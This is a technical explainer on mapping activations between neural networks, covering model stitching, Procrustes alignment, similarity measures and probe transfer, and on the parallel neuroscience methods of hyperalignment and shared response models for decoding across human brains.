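# Translating activations between neural networks: model stitching, relative representations and the comparison with hyperalignment of brains

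## Why does a readout built for one network fail on another?

Translating activations between neural networks means fitting a map that turns the internal numbers of one trained network into numbers that a second network can use. This is needed because two networks can do the same task equally well while placing the same information along different internal directions. Neuroscientists met a similar problem in people's brains and responded with hyperalignment, which maps each person's brain responses into a common space. In both cases, the practical question is how well a tool fitted on one system works on another.

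### Activations, seeds and readouts

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using a table of adjustable weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces for an input is called that input's activation vector, or representation, at that layer. Each number in the list belongs to one unit, so a layer with 512 units turns every image or sentence into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, stack these vectors into a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, and the formulas below use the same layout.

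A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights. Training then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Two networks with the same architecture and dataset but different seeds usually reach similar accuracy with quite different weights.

A readout is any fixed rule that takes activations and produces a score, a label or an output. A simple example is a probe, a direction in activation space that scores a concept, such as whether a film review is favourable, by multiplying each activation by a matching weight and adding the products. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) cuts a network at a chosen layer into a lower half, which computes the activation vector, and an upper half, which turns that vector into the final answer. The upper half is also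 a readout, though a large one. All these rules identify activations by their position in the vector, so a probe that puts a large weight on unit 17 works only while unit 17 carries the same information as when the probe was fitted.

### What training leaves open

In its basic form, the loss depends only on the network's outputs, so two internal layouts that give the same outputs have the same loss. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) call a change of weights a symmetry if it alters the internal coordinates but not the network's function. Reordering units is the simplest example. Swapping units 3 and 8, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every value computed after them unchanged.

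Let X hold the activations of one layer and W the weights of the next, which starts by computing XW. Let Q be any invertible matrix, such as a rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that replacing X with XQ and W with Q⁻¹W does not change the network's output, because XQQ⁻¹W = XW. But a readout that a researcher fitted on X now receives XQ, and its weights have not been multiplied by Q⁻¹ to compensate.

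*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task perfectly, for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. These solutions permit almost any layout of the hidden activations. In one example, the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant and the outputs are unchanged. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the solutions all share one geometry and differ only by a rotation or reflection. Requiring the network to tolerate noise in its weights also limits the possible layouts. Ordinary training often penalises large weights, which gives some reason to expect the layouts of real networks to differ by something closer to a rotation or reflection than to an arbitrary change.

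Theory for more realistic networks supports the same conclusion. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) restate Roeder and colleagues' result that a classifier or next-word predictor trained perfectly on unlimited data ends up with the same last hidden layer every time, up to an unknown linear map. They extend this to earlier layers, which come out the same up to a rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error that depends on how strongly the later layers distort distances. Real training is imperfect and uses finite data, so these theorems describe a limiting case.

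Many layers also lack exact rotation freedom, because a function that acts on each unit separately ties the activations to their axes. For example, rotating a list of non-negative numbers can make some of them negative, and a layer that replaces negatives with zero could never produce those. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have more freedom in the residual stream, a running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output. Li and Shen show that rotating the whole stream leaves the model's function unchanged, provided the scaling factors in the normalisation steps are first merged into the neighbouring weights.

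*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) keeps those scaling factors where they are. In many recent language models, the only coordinate changes that then leave the function exactly the same are reorderings and sign flips, so coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. When Sweeney applied random changes of the kind each architecture permits to seven models with up to eight billion parameters, the raw output scores changed by at most 0.00013. GPT-2's normalisation subtracts the mean, which rules out sign flips, and applying random ones changed its scores by more than 100.

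### A worked example in two dimensions

In a layer with two units, network A might produce the activation vector (2, 1) for a positive case and (−2, 1) for a negative one. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate, so it scores them 2 and −2. If any score above zero counts as positive, the probe classifies both cases correctly.

Network B makes the same distinction, but its activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees. The positive case now lies at (−1, 2) and the negative case at (−1, −2). The same probe scores both at −1, so it calls both negative and is right half the time, no better than guessing. B has lost no information, because its second coordinate separates the cases as cleanly as A's first coordinate did.

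Repairing the probe requires paired examples, which are inputs run through both networks so that each activation vector in A can be matched with one in B. Here, two pairs are enough to recover the map. Adding the two vectors in each network shows that (0, 2) in A corresponds to (−2, 0) in B, so (0, 1) maps to (−1, 0). Subtracting them shows that (4, 0) corresponds to (0, 4), so (1, 0) maps to (0, 1). These two results determine the rotation. Applying it to the original probe, (1, 0), gives a new probe, (0, 1). On B's activations, the new probe gives 2 and −2, the same scores the original gave in A.

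One measure of such a transfer is retention, which is the transferred readout's performance as a share of that of the target's own readout, after subtracting chance from both. The untranslated probe's accuracy is 50 per cent, which is chance level, so its retention is zero. The translated probe's retention is 100 per cent.

The example is also a small case of Sweeney's relabelling, because B's first coordinate is A's second with the sign reversed. Reordering units and flipping signs could not undo a rotation by 30 degrees, because each unit of B would then mix both units of A.

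A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to activations to change what a model does. If the map between the networks is a rotation or reflection, the same matrix converts both the steering direction and the probe. If the map also stretches some directions, its matrix still converts the steering direction, but the probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of that matrix, which cancels the stretching and keeps the probe's scores the same.

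### How much freedom should the map have?

Researchers choose the kind of map before they fit it. The table lists the usual families of maps, each of which contains the ones above it. The definitions follow Klabunde and colleagues, and the numbers of free parameters are calculated for a layer of 512 units.

| Family | What the map can do | What it preserves | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder units | Each unit's responses; all lengths and angles | None, only a choice of order |
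| Orthogonal | Rotate and reflect | All lengths and angles, but not individual units | 130,816 |
| General linear | Also stretch and shear | Straight lines and the zero point; not lengths or angles | 262,144 |
| Affine | Also add a constant shift | Straight lines; not lengths, angles or the zero point | 262,656 |

Klabunde and colleagues include only invertible maps in the last two families. A fitted map need not be invertible, and one that discards directions loses any information along them.

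*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes one-to-one matching of neurons as the most stringent notion of similarity. Loosening this requirement never worsens the best fit, because a larger family of maps still includes every map in the smaller one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves this and checks it on 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models. Affine maps always gave the highest similarity, followed by orthogonal maps with uniform scaling and then plain orthogonal maps.

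A good fit by a general linear map is weaker evidence that two networks are alike than a good fit by an orthogonal map. Suppose B had produced (5, 5) and (0, 3) in the worked example. No rotation turns (2, 1) into the much longer vector (5, 5), so an orthogonal map would fail to fit, which would be evidence that the networks differ. A general linear map has four free numbers in two dimensions, and two pairs of points supply four equations, so it would fit these or any other values of B perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that once a layer has at least as many units as there are examples, a similarity score that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation of full rank. Testing the map on examples that weren't used to fit it guards against mistaking such a fit for similarity.

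Researchers disagree about which differences between networks' activations a comparison should ignore. Raghu and colleagues, whose argument Klabunde and colleagues summarise, favoured ignoring all invertible linear differences because the next layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to stretching of the activations. They also observe that networks trained from different seeds agree on the directions along which their activations vary most, so distances between examples carry over from seed to seed. A measure that ignores stretching discards that agreement. The disagreement matters less if the only goal is a working readout. Almudévar and Ortega often found that one network could use another's activations for the task even where the two geometries matched poorly, so a rigid map can understate how usable one network's activations are to another.

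### The Procrustes solution

The best-fitting orthogonal map has an exact formula. If A and B hold the paired activations of the two networks, one row per input, Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix M that minimises the sum of squared differences between AM and B. Because M preserves lengths, minimising this sum is equivalent to maximising the overlap between AM and B, which depends on the data only through the cross-product AᵀB.

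The singular value decomposition factors any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a set of stretches along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Applied to AᵀB, it gives USVᵀ, where S holds the stretches, or singular values. Csiszárik and colleagues give the best orthogonal map as M = UVᵀ, which leaves out the singular values.

In the worked example, AᵀB has rows (0, 8) and (−2, 0), with singular values 8 and 2. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is the same 90-degree rotation. Researchers usually subtract each unit's average before computing AᵀB. With only two examples, this would put both points on a single line, and the data could not distinguish a rotation from a reflection. Similarly, in large layers the data cannot determine the map along directions in which the paired examples never vary.

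In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from different seeds and measured how consistently a given coordinate ranks and spaces the same images across runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Before alignment, consistency was 0.003. They then fitted a Procrustes map on half of the test images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Consistency on the other half rose to 0.813.

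Reordering the units would also have produced a figure near zero before alignment, so 0.003 alone is not enough evidence that the networks differ by a rotation. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) pairs units before comparing them and reports that the axes of separately trained networks agree more than chance would allow. However, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared the residual streams of nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that they were related by rotations statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Feature-reading tools built for one seed failed on another unless the rotation was applied. This contrast is roughly what one would expect if functions acting on single units determine the axes, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

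### Scores that measure similarity without translating

Many methods compare networks without fitting a map that a readout could use. They often start from the representational similarity matrix, which has one row and one column per input. Each entry is the similarity of two inputs' activation vectors, for instance their dot product or correlation. In the worked example, each vector has a dot product of 5 with itself and −3 with the other in both networks, because rotation preserves lengths and angles. According to *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), two networks have identical matrices exactly when their activations can be produced from one shared set of responses by orthogonal maps.

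Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations correlate most strongly. Invertible linear differences between the networks don't affect the result. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' similarity matrices after subtracting averages. Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect its common linear form, but uneven stretching does.

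In the example, networks A and B have a perfect CKA score of 1, but the untranslated probe has a retention of zero. CKA measures how closely the geometries match but doesn't provide a way to move the probe from one network to the other. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, treat measuring similarity and bridging two systems into a shared space as separate objectives. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) also argues that populations with quite different internal organisation can have the same CKA value. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise found that similarity scores do not reliably indicate how well one network performs on another's activations.

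### The parallel with brains

When two people look at the same picture, their brains represent much of the same information about it but arrange it differently at a fine scale. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may share a function such as recognising objects but implement it differently in their brains, much as trained networks share a function but differ in their weights. Anatomy gives a coarse correspondence between two brains, as matching layers do between two networks with the same architecture. Within a region, though, the same location in two brains may respond to different things, so a classifier that relies on one person's fine pattern can fail on another's for the same reason that the probe failed on network B. Neuroscientists therefore map different people's responses into a common space before comparing them, and hyperalignment does this with repeated Procrustes fits.

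## How does hyperalignment let a decoder work on a new brain?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, often 3 millimetres across, and records one number for each voxel every two or three seconds. The numbers from one region at one moment make up an activation vector, in which each voxel plays the role of a unit in a network. A decoder is a readout that uses this vector to predict, for example, whether the person is looking at a face or a house.

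### Why matching anatomy is not enough

The standard way to compare two brains is to warp each scan onto a template until the main landmarks or folds line up, then treat voxels at the same template position as equivalent. This works for coarse features. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2011), in *A Common, High-Dimensional Model of the Representational Space in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*, studied a region on the underside of the brain that supports object recognition. Its areas that prefer faces or places lie in fairly consistent positions from person to person. Finer distinctions, such as between dog faces and monkey faces, depend on smaller patterns of activity, and earlier studies had not found those patterns arranged consistently across people.

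Researchers can see the mismatch by correlating the responses of one point in a person's cortex with those of the same template point in someone else, and then with those of that point's neighbours. *Hyperalignment*, a review of the method by Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), reports that after anatomical alignment the neighbours correlate almost as well as the matching point. Template position therefore does little to identify the corresponding point in another brain. After hyperalignment, the correlation drops steeply within about 3 millimetres, the width of one voxel.

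### Building the common space

Hyperalignment matches people by how their voxels respond, using their responses to the same film as paired examples. In the 2011 study, 21 people watched *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in the scanner. For the chosen region in each hemisphere, each person's data formed a matrix with 2,205 rows, one per time point, and 500 columns, one per voxel. Row 900 of every matrix holds the response to the same moment of the film, so the rows correspond across people, although the voxels in a given column do not.

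The procedure then runs as follows:

1. One person's matrix serves as the first template, and Procrustes alignment rotates a second person's matrix onto it.
2. The average of the two becomes the new template. A third person joins by alignment to that average, and so on until everyone has joined.
3. Everyone's data go through alignment again, this time to the template from the first pass. The average of the results is the final template.
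4. One last Procrustes fit gives each person an orthogonal matrix that maps their voxels to the final template.

Hyperalignment looks for the maps Rᵢ that minimise the sum over people of the squared differences between BᵢRᵢ and M, where Bᵢ is person i's data, Rᵢ is that person's map and M is the average of all the mapped data. For two people, the singular value decomposition gives the exact answer. For more than two, the maps and the template M depend on each other, so there is no closed formula and the maps have to be fitted in rounds, as Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022) note in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*.

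They also show that the result depends on the order in which people enter. A group of m people can enter in m! orders, and each can lead to a different common space. A related method, generalised Procrustes analysis, repeatedly aligns everyone to the current average and leaves only an overall rotation undetermined. This rotation matters little to a decoder fitted in the common space, because everyone's data rotate together.

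Once Rᵢ has been fitted, it applies to any later data from the same voxels. Multiplying a new activation vector by Rᵢ moves it into the common space, and multiplying a vector in the common space by the transpose of Rᵢ moves it back into that person's voxel space. The film is needed only to fit Rᵢ, so the decoder can be for something unrelated to the film.

### Testing a decoder on someone else

Between-subject classification tests whether the maps work. Researchers train a classifier on data from all but one person, then map the remaining person's data into the common space and test the classifier on it. They repeat this with each person left out in turn. To interpret the accuracy, they compare it with the accuracy of the same test after anatomical alignment alone and with that of a classifier trained on the person's own data.

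Haxby and colleagues first tested whether the classifier could identify 18-second segments of the film. They fitted the maps on one half of the film and used the other half to test whether the classifier could distinguish each segment from more than 1,000 alternatives. Accuracy was 70.6 per cent after hyperalignment and 32.0 per cent after anatomical alignment, with chance below 1 per cent. They could not train a classifier on the same person's data, because each segment occurs only once. Two further tests also used maps fitted on the film, but ten of the participants looked at still images of seven kinds of faces and objects, and the other 11 looked at images of six animal species.

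Two later studies applied hyperalignment to brain areas that control movement. Kilmarx, Oblak and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a common template for neural reinforcement of finger individuation*, scanned 17 people as they pressed one of four fingers at a time. They eventually aim to help stroke patients who can no longer move their fingers separately, by giving them feedback on how closely their brain activity matches a healthy pattern. The target pattern has to come from other people because these patients may be unable to produce it themselves. Al-Wasity, Vogt and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment of motor cortical areas based on motor imagery during action observation*, asked ten people to imagine lifting, knocking or throwing. The researchers fitted the maps on data from a separate session, in which the same people watched and imagined 25 blends of those movements.

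The table gives accuracy in per cent, with retention relative to the person's own classifier in brackets.

| Task | Chance | Own classifier | Anatomical alignment | Hyperalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces and objects (Haxby and colleagues, 2011) | 14.3 | 63.2 | 44.6 (62) | 63.9 (101) |
| Animal species (Haxby and colleagues, 2011) | 16.7 | 68.9 | 37.4 (40) | 68.0 (98) |
| Finger presses (Kilmarx and colleagues) | 25.0 | 94.7 | 46.0 (30) | 88.8 (92) |
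| Imagined actions (Al-Wasity and colleagues) | 33.3 | 48.3 | 37.1 (25) | 67.1 (225) |

Translation can lose information even when retention is near 100 per cent. In the 2011 study, the between-subject classifier was trained on data from nine or ten people and each person's own classifier on data from one, so the extra training data could have made up for information lost in the mapping. The finger study is a tougher test because each person's own classifier was already close to perfect, and hyperalignment fell about six percentage points short in that study.

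Al-Wasity and colleagues ran the alignment with 2,000 different orders of participants, and the figure of 225 per cent comes from the order that gave the best accuracy. The median order gave an accuracy of 52.9 per cent, which puts retention at about 131 per cent. They also chose the 130 voxels by how well those voxels supported decoding in the session that supplied the test data, which can inflate the accuracies. In a separate map of small spheres across motor cortex, the best sphere reached 47.5 per cent after hyperalignment and 38.75 per cent after anatomical alignment. Hyperalignment probably does have an advantage, but its size is much less certain than the figure of 225 per cent makes it seem.

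The order in which participants entered the template made almost no difference for finger presses. Kilmarx and colleagues also tried 2,000 orders and found a mean accuracy of 88.95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval less than one percentage point wide. They suggest that imagined movements may vary more between people than real ones, so an unusual participant can distort the template more. They add that the different sample sizes, 17 people and ten, may also contribute. Al-Wasity and colleagues point out that the last person to enter accounts for half of the first-pass template.

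### What the shared film has to cover

As with networks, the paired examples determine the map only along the directions in which they vary. An orthogonal map in 500 dimensions has 124,750 free parameters, and responses to a few categories of still images vary within only a small part of the space.

In the 2011 study, maps fitted on still images worked well for those images but poorly for the film. On the images, accuracy was 62.9 per cent for faces and objects, about the same as with maps fitted on the film, and 76.2 per cent for animals, compared with 68.0 per cent using the film maps. On film segments, accuracy in the participants who had seen faces and objects was 17.6 per cent with the image maps and 65.8 per cent with the film maps. In those who had seen animals, it was 28.3 and 74.9 per cent.

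The film seems to work for alignment because it evokes a wide variety of brain states, not because it happens to contain the test categories. When Haxby and colleagues removed every time point at which a monkey, dog, insect or bird appeared, along with the following 30 seconds, accuracy on the still images barely changed. Film responses are also easier to tell apart than responses to still images. In a matched comparison where chance was 14 per cent, a classifier identified single moments of the film 74.5 per cent of the time and single moments of the still-image experiment 32.5 per cent of the time.

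The number of shared dimensions also depends on the stimuli. The researchers applied principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the average film responses. Classification with the top 35 components was about as accurate as with all 1,000 original dimensions. Twelve components were enough for the faces and objects and nine for the animals, but the components from one set did poorly on the other. The figure of 35 therefore describes this region's responses to this film, and there is no reason to treat it as a fixed property of the cortex.

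Kilmarx and colleagues tested the same dependence by leaving fingers out when they fitted the maps. The classifier still recognised missing fingers 69.3 per cent of the time when one was left out and 56.9 per cent of the time when two were, where chance was 25 per cent. With three missing, overall accuracy fell to 35.6 per cent. Other people's data can therefore supply a pattern that a patient cannot produce, provided the remaining movements determine enough of the map. Kilmarx and colleagues estimate that a patient would need distinct patterns for at least two fingers.

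### Individual layouts as mixtures

Each column of a person's map contains one weight per voxel. Plotted on the cortex, these weights form a picture, which the 2020 review calls a topographic basis function. According to the review, any response pattern in a person's brain is approximately a weighted sum of these pictures. The coefficients in the sum are the stimulus's coordinates in the common space, which everyone shares, but the pictures differ from person to person.

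For the two-unit networks in the worked example, we can use network A's coordinates as the common space, so the positive case is (2, 1). B's basis patterns are (0, 1) for the first dimension and (−1, 0) for the second. Multiplying the first pattern by 2 and the second by 1, then adding the results, gives (−1, 2), which is B's activation vector for that case.

Hyperalignment can predict where functional areas are in a person's brain without testing for them directly. Researchers usually locate a person's face-preferring area with a scan that compares responses to faces and objects. With hyperalignment, they can instead take the results of that scan from other people, map them into the common space and project them into the new person's cortex. Haxby and colleagues report local correlations above 0.80 between these predictions and the person's own maps in several visual regions.

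They go further and argue that overlapping mixtures describe the cortex better than a patchwork of areas with clear borders. As evidence, they note that the difference between faces and objects accounts for 7 per cent of the variance in responses to the film, while the first principal component accounts for 22 per cent and all 35 together for 58 per cent. This is weaker support than it seems, because the first principal component is by definition the direction with the most variance, so a contrast chosen in advance will nearly always account for less. The axes of the common space can also rotate freely without changing the fit, as the review acknowledges, so there is no special reason to treat any single basis function as a building block of the brain. The successful predictions do support the more modest claim that people share a space of responses and differ in how it is laid out on the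 cortex.

### Whole brains, and alignment by connectivity

Hyperalignment can combine any voxel with any other within a region. Used on the whole cortex, it would mix signals from distant areas with different functions. Searchlight hyperalignment avoids this by fitting separate maps in small overlapping patches and adding them up into one large matrix, so that each voxel is combined only with nearby ones.

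The large matrix is no longer orthogonal, so it no longer preserves the distances between activation vectors exactly. Andreella and colleagues object to this and to letting the researcher choose the patch size. Their alternative, ProMises, keeps a single orthogonal map but favours nearby voxels. It takes the usual cross-product between a person's data and the template, adds a matrix kF and applies the Procrustes solution to the sum. Each entry of F is exp(−d), where d is the distance between two voxels, and the number k sets how strongly nearby voxels are favoured. Adding kF also makes the solution unique. In data from four fMRI studies, ProMises improved between-subject classification over standard hyperalignment.

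The 2020 review reports, however, that relaxing strict orthogonality a little improves classification. It also reports that canonical correlation analysis, which does not have to preserve distances, does worse unless researchers constrain it to nearly orthogonal maps. The shared response model (SRM) instead fixes a small number of shared dimensions in advance, which appears to filter out noise.

All of these methods fit maps to responses. Connectivity hyperalignment applies the same algorithm to a different matrix, where each row stands for a target elsewhere in the brain and each entry is a measure of how closely one voxel's activity follows that target's over time. Because the targets correspond across people, the rows do too, even if people watch different films or simply rest in the scanner.

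Response and connectivity hyperalignment mostly agree, but each does best on its own kind of data. In a comparison that Haxby and colleagues summarise, the average correlation between people's connectivity profiles was 0.15 after anatomical alignment, 0.58 after response hyperalignment and 0.67 after connectivity hyperalignment. Response hyperalignment was better for identifying film segments, with an accuracy of 13.7 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for connectivity hyperalignment and 1.0 per cent for anatomical alignment. A hybrid method fits both kinds of data at once. *Behaviorally-relevant features of observed actions dominate cortical representational geometry in natural vision* used it to derive maps from about an hour of film, then applied them to a separate experiment on observed actions.

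### Adding a person to a finished template

A researcher would want to build the template and decoder once and then add people. The two movement studies got different results when they tested this. Kilmarx and colleagues found no significant difference between adding someone to a finished template and including them when building it. In the imagined-action study, accuracy fell from 67.1 to 54.6 per cent when the person was added afterwards, though with ten participants the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Kilmarx and colleagues attribute the contrast to their larger template, built from 16 people rather than nine, and to the clearer signals from real movements.

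With hyperalignment, accuracy stopped improving significantly after the new person had provided two of the eight runs, or 40 trials, which take about 11 minutes. A classifier trained only on that person's data kept improving up to three runs. The reduction in data is modest in this task, which has four categories and strong signals. Hyperalignment can save more data for decoders with richer outputs.

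### Carrying encoding models between people

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a description of the stimulus, which is the reverse of what a decoder does. For *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018) scanned 18 people while they watched 63 minutes of a nature documentary. They labelled the film with words such as "giraffe" and "eating", and turned each word into 300 numbers that reflect how it is used in news text. The model learned to predict the activity at each point on the cortex from these numbers.

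For each test, they mapped the responses of 17 people through the common space into the cortex of the eighteenth and averaged them. They trained the model on the averaged responses to three quarters of the film and tested it on the eighteenth person's responses to the remaining quarter. Over the best-predicted points, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.135, compared with 0.120 for anatomical alignment and 0.124 for a model trained on the person's own data.

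By these averages, anatomical alignment does almost as well as hyperalignment, retaining 97 per cent of the performance of the person's own model. The difference is clearer in the maps of where the model predicts well. The correlation between a person's own map and the transferred one was 0.542 with anatomical alignment and 0.719 with hyperalignment. The anatomically aligned model also predicted a point's neighbours nearly as well as the point itself, while the hyperaligned model was almost as spatially precise as the person's own. Van Uden and colleagues had expected anatomical alignment to do worse than it did. They note that their template matched the folds of the cortex, which works better than older methods, and that the models had only about 45 minutes of training data.

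The paired examples need not resemble the data used to train the model. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* trained a language encoding model on one person's responses to five hours of spoken stories, then transferred it to another person with a converter fitted on responses to silent films. This works because many brain regions respond to the same concepts in pictures and in words. The method could let researchers map how meaning is represented in the brains of children, or of people who have trouble understanding language. Earlier work had transferred decoders of story content in the same way.

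### Image decoders and the data they need

Most recent decoders that reconstruct pictures from brain scans rely on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions, but only about 1,000 were shown to several of them. *Duala* (2026) notes that methods that need identical stimuli align people's brain responses in fine detail but cannot use most of this dataset, while methods that learn a shared space from everyone's separate images can blur the distinctions between categories in a new person.

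A well-known system of the second type is MindEye2, which gives each person a linear map into a shared space, followed by a large common decoder. *VoxelFormer* (2025) reports that MindEye2, after training on about 250 hours of scans from seven people, needs one hour from a new person to match an earlier model that had all 40 hours of that person's data. That hour is used to adjust the entire decoder as well as the map, so this is not retention in the sense used for the classifiers above. *StableMind* (2026) argues that such adjustment can become unstable when data are scarce, and that earlier methods did little to address this.

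*CHORUS* (2026) stays closer to the original idea. It keeps the decoder frozen and aligns a new person's activity with the average response of the people who supplied the training data.

### Does the common space carry signal or noise?

Hyperalignment and SRM fit their maps to noisy recordings, so the maps can pick up some of the noise. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues, 2026) compares them with a new method, MED-VAE, on four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. MED-VAE gives each person an encoder that compresses brain activity into a shared space and a decoder that turns it back into voxel activity. To align people in that space, it also trains a single decoder, common to everyone, to take a person's compressed activity and reconstruct how an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, responds to the image that person is viewing. Because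 the network provides the common reference, people can see entirely different images during training.

The researchers fitted SRM and Procrustes alignment on 872 shared images and trained MED-VAE on the images that people did not share. They then tested all three methods on 128 other images that all four people had seen. The task was to take one person's response to an image and find another person's response to the same image. MED-VAE succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time, SRM 21.8 per cent and Procrustes 18.4 per cent, with chance at 0.8 per cent. SRM and Procrustes both aligned people noticeably better on the images used for fitting than on the test images, which is a sign of overfitting.

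In a second test, the researchers mapped a person's activity into the common space and back. Procrustes and SRM reproduced the original recording more accurately than MED-VAE, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.71 against 0.61. But a recording contains random noise as well as the response to the image. When the researchers compared the result with a separate recording of the same person viewing the same image, the three methods scored between 0.17 and 0.19, with no significant difference, so the older methods' advantage came from reproducing noise.

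The team then translated brain activity from one person to another and fed it to a MindEye2 decoder trained only on the receiving person, with no further adjustment. With 32 shared dimensions, the decoder's retrieval accuracy was 76.7 per cent for MED-VAE, 64.3 for SRM and 49.5 for Procrustes. With 512 dimensions the accuracies were closer, at 86.5, 83.1 and 81.3 per cent, and SRM and Procrustes both beat MED-VAE on a reverse version of the retrieval test.

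Part of MED-VAE's lead therefore comes from the tight limit on dimensions, which puts Procrustes at a disadvantage because it normally keeps every dimension and here received only the 32 strongest from each person. MED-VAE also trained on roughly ten times as many images per person. This is an advantage of not needing shared stimuli, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lead comes from a better method and how much from more data. Adding a new person took as little as a tenth of the dataset's scanning time, or three to four sessions, and didn't change the shared space.

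### What is peculiar to one person

An orthogonal map between spaces of equal size discards no information. Information that only one person's brain carries therefore survives hyperalignment, but it does not match the template, so a decoder trained on other people's data would not learn to use it. Researchers discard this information when they keep only the dimensions that people share, as in the 35-component model or SRM. MED-VAE is restricted in another way, because its space mainly captures structure that ResNet-50 also represents.

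The differences between people that remain after hyperalignment reflect real individual variation as well as noise. Haxby and colleagues measured how people differed from one another in two independent sets of recordings. As expected, the differences were smaller after hyperalignment than after anatomical alignment, but they were more consistent between the two sets in 82 per cent of the patches of cortex tested. The gain in consistency came mainly from fine-scale patterns, and fine-scale differences also predicted general intelligence scores better than coarse ones did.

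## What does the shared response model find when the subjects are networks?

Hyperalignment gives the common space as many dimensions as there are voxels. *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that lets the researcher choose a smaller number. In 2018, Lu and colleagues applied this shared response model (SRM) to neural networks, treating each network as a subject.

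### Fitting the model

SRM treats each person's data as one shared set of responses, arranged differently in each brain, plus an error:

Xᵢ = WᵢS + Eᵢ

Xᵢ has one row per voxel and one column per time point, which is the transpose of the layout used so far. S, which holds the shared responses, also has one column per time point but only k rows, one for each shared dimension. Each column of Wᵢ is person i's voxel pattern for one shared dimension. Fitting the model means finding the Wᵢ and S that minimise the sum over people of the squared differences between Xᵢ and WᵢS. The columns of each Wᵢ must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, so multiplying S by Wᵢ preserves the lengths of S's columns and the angles between them.

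As in hyperalignment, the fit proceeds in rounds, here alternating between two steps until the error stops falling:

1. With every Wᵢ fixed, the best S is the average over people of WᵢᵀXᵢ, which is their data translated into the shared dimensions.
2. With S fixed, finding each person's Wᵢ is a Procrustes problem, and the singular value decomposition of XᵢSᵀ gives the answer.

Chen and colleagues' full version also estimates a noise level for each person, so noisier recordings get less weight. It matched film segments between people more accurately than the simple version.

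The number k controls how much of each person's data the model fits. If k equals the number of voxels, the solution matches hyperalignment's. A smaller k keeps the patterns that best reproduce everyone's data and leaves the rest as error. Chen and colleagues tested this on 16 people who had watched an episode of *Sherlock*. They split the people into two groups, fitted a model to each on half the episode, and correlated the groups' average responses to the other half. With all 813 dimensions, the correlation was about the same as they got by blurring the scans over 6 millimetres, and with 50 dimensions it was a third higher.

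SRM measures the error in voxel space, whereas hyperalignment compares WᵢᵀXᵢ with S in the shared space. The two approaches are equivalent when k equals the number of voxels. With a smaller k, measuring the error in the shared space often fails, because the fit can make the error tiny by choosing directions along which activity varies little in every subject. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the classification accuracy of this approach fell as its training error decreased.

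As with generalised Procrustes analysis, the overall rotation is arbitrary, so a readout built in one common space works in a separately fitted one only after a rotation aligns the two. Within a single common space, readouts transfer between subjects. Chen and colleagues left one person out while fitting the template, added them afterwards, and classified the still images that person saw. A classifier trained on other people's data was slightly more accurate than one trained on the person's own.

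A readout can also depend on information that the shared dimensions leave out. In another experiment, 40 people heard an ambiguous story after receiving background that favoured one of two interpretations. A classifier identified which background each person had received with 72 per cent accuracy from the original scans, but performed near chance on the response shared by all 40. When the researchers subtracted that shared response and then kept only what people given the same background had in common, accuracy rose to 82 per cent.

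### Why matching similarity matrices imply a shared representation

Lu and colleagues' result about identical similarity matrices has a short proof. Suppose first that networks A and B share one representation S, so that A = W_A S and B = W_B S, where W_A and W_B have orthonormal columns. In SRM's layout, A's similarity matrix is AᵀA = SᵀW_AᵀW_A S. Since W_AᵀW_A is the identity matrix, this equals SᵀS. The same calculation for B gives SᵀS, so the two similarity matrices are identical.

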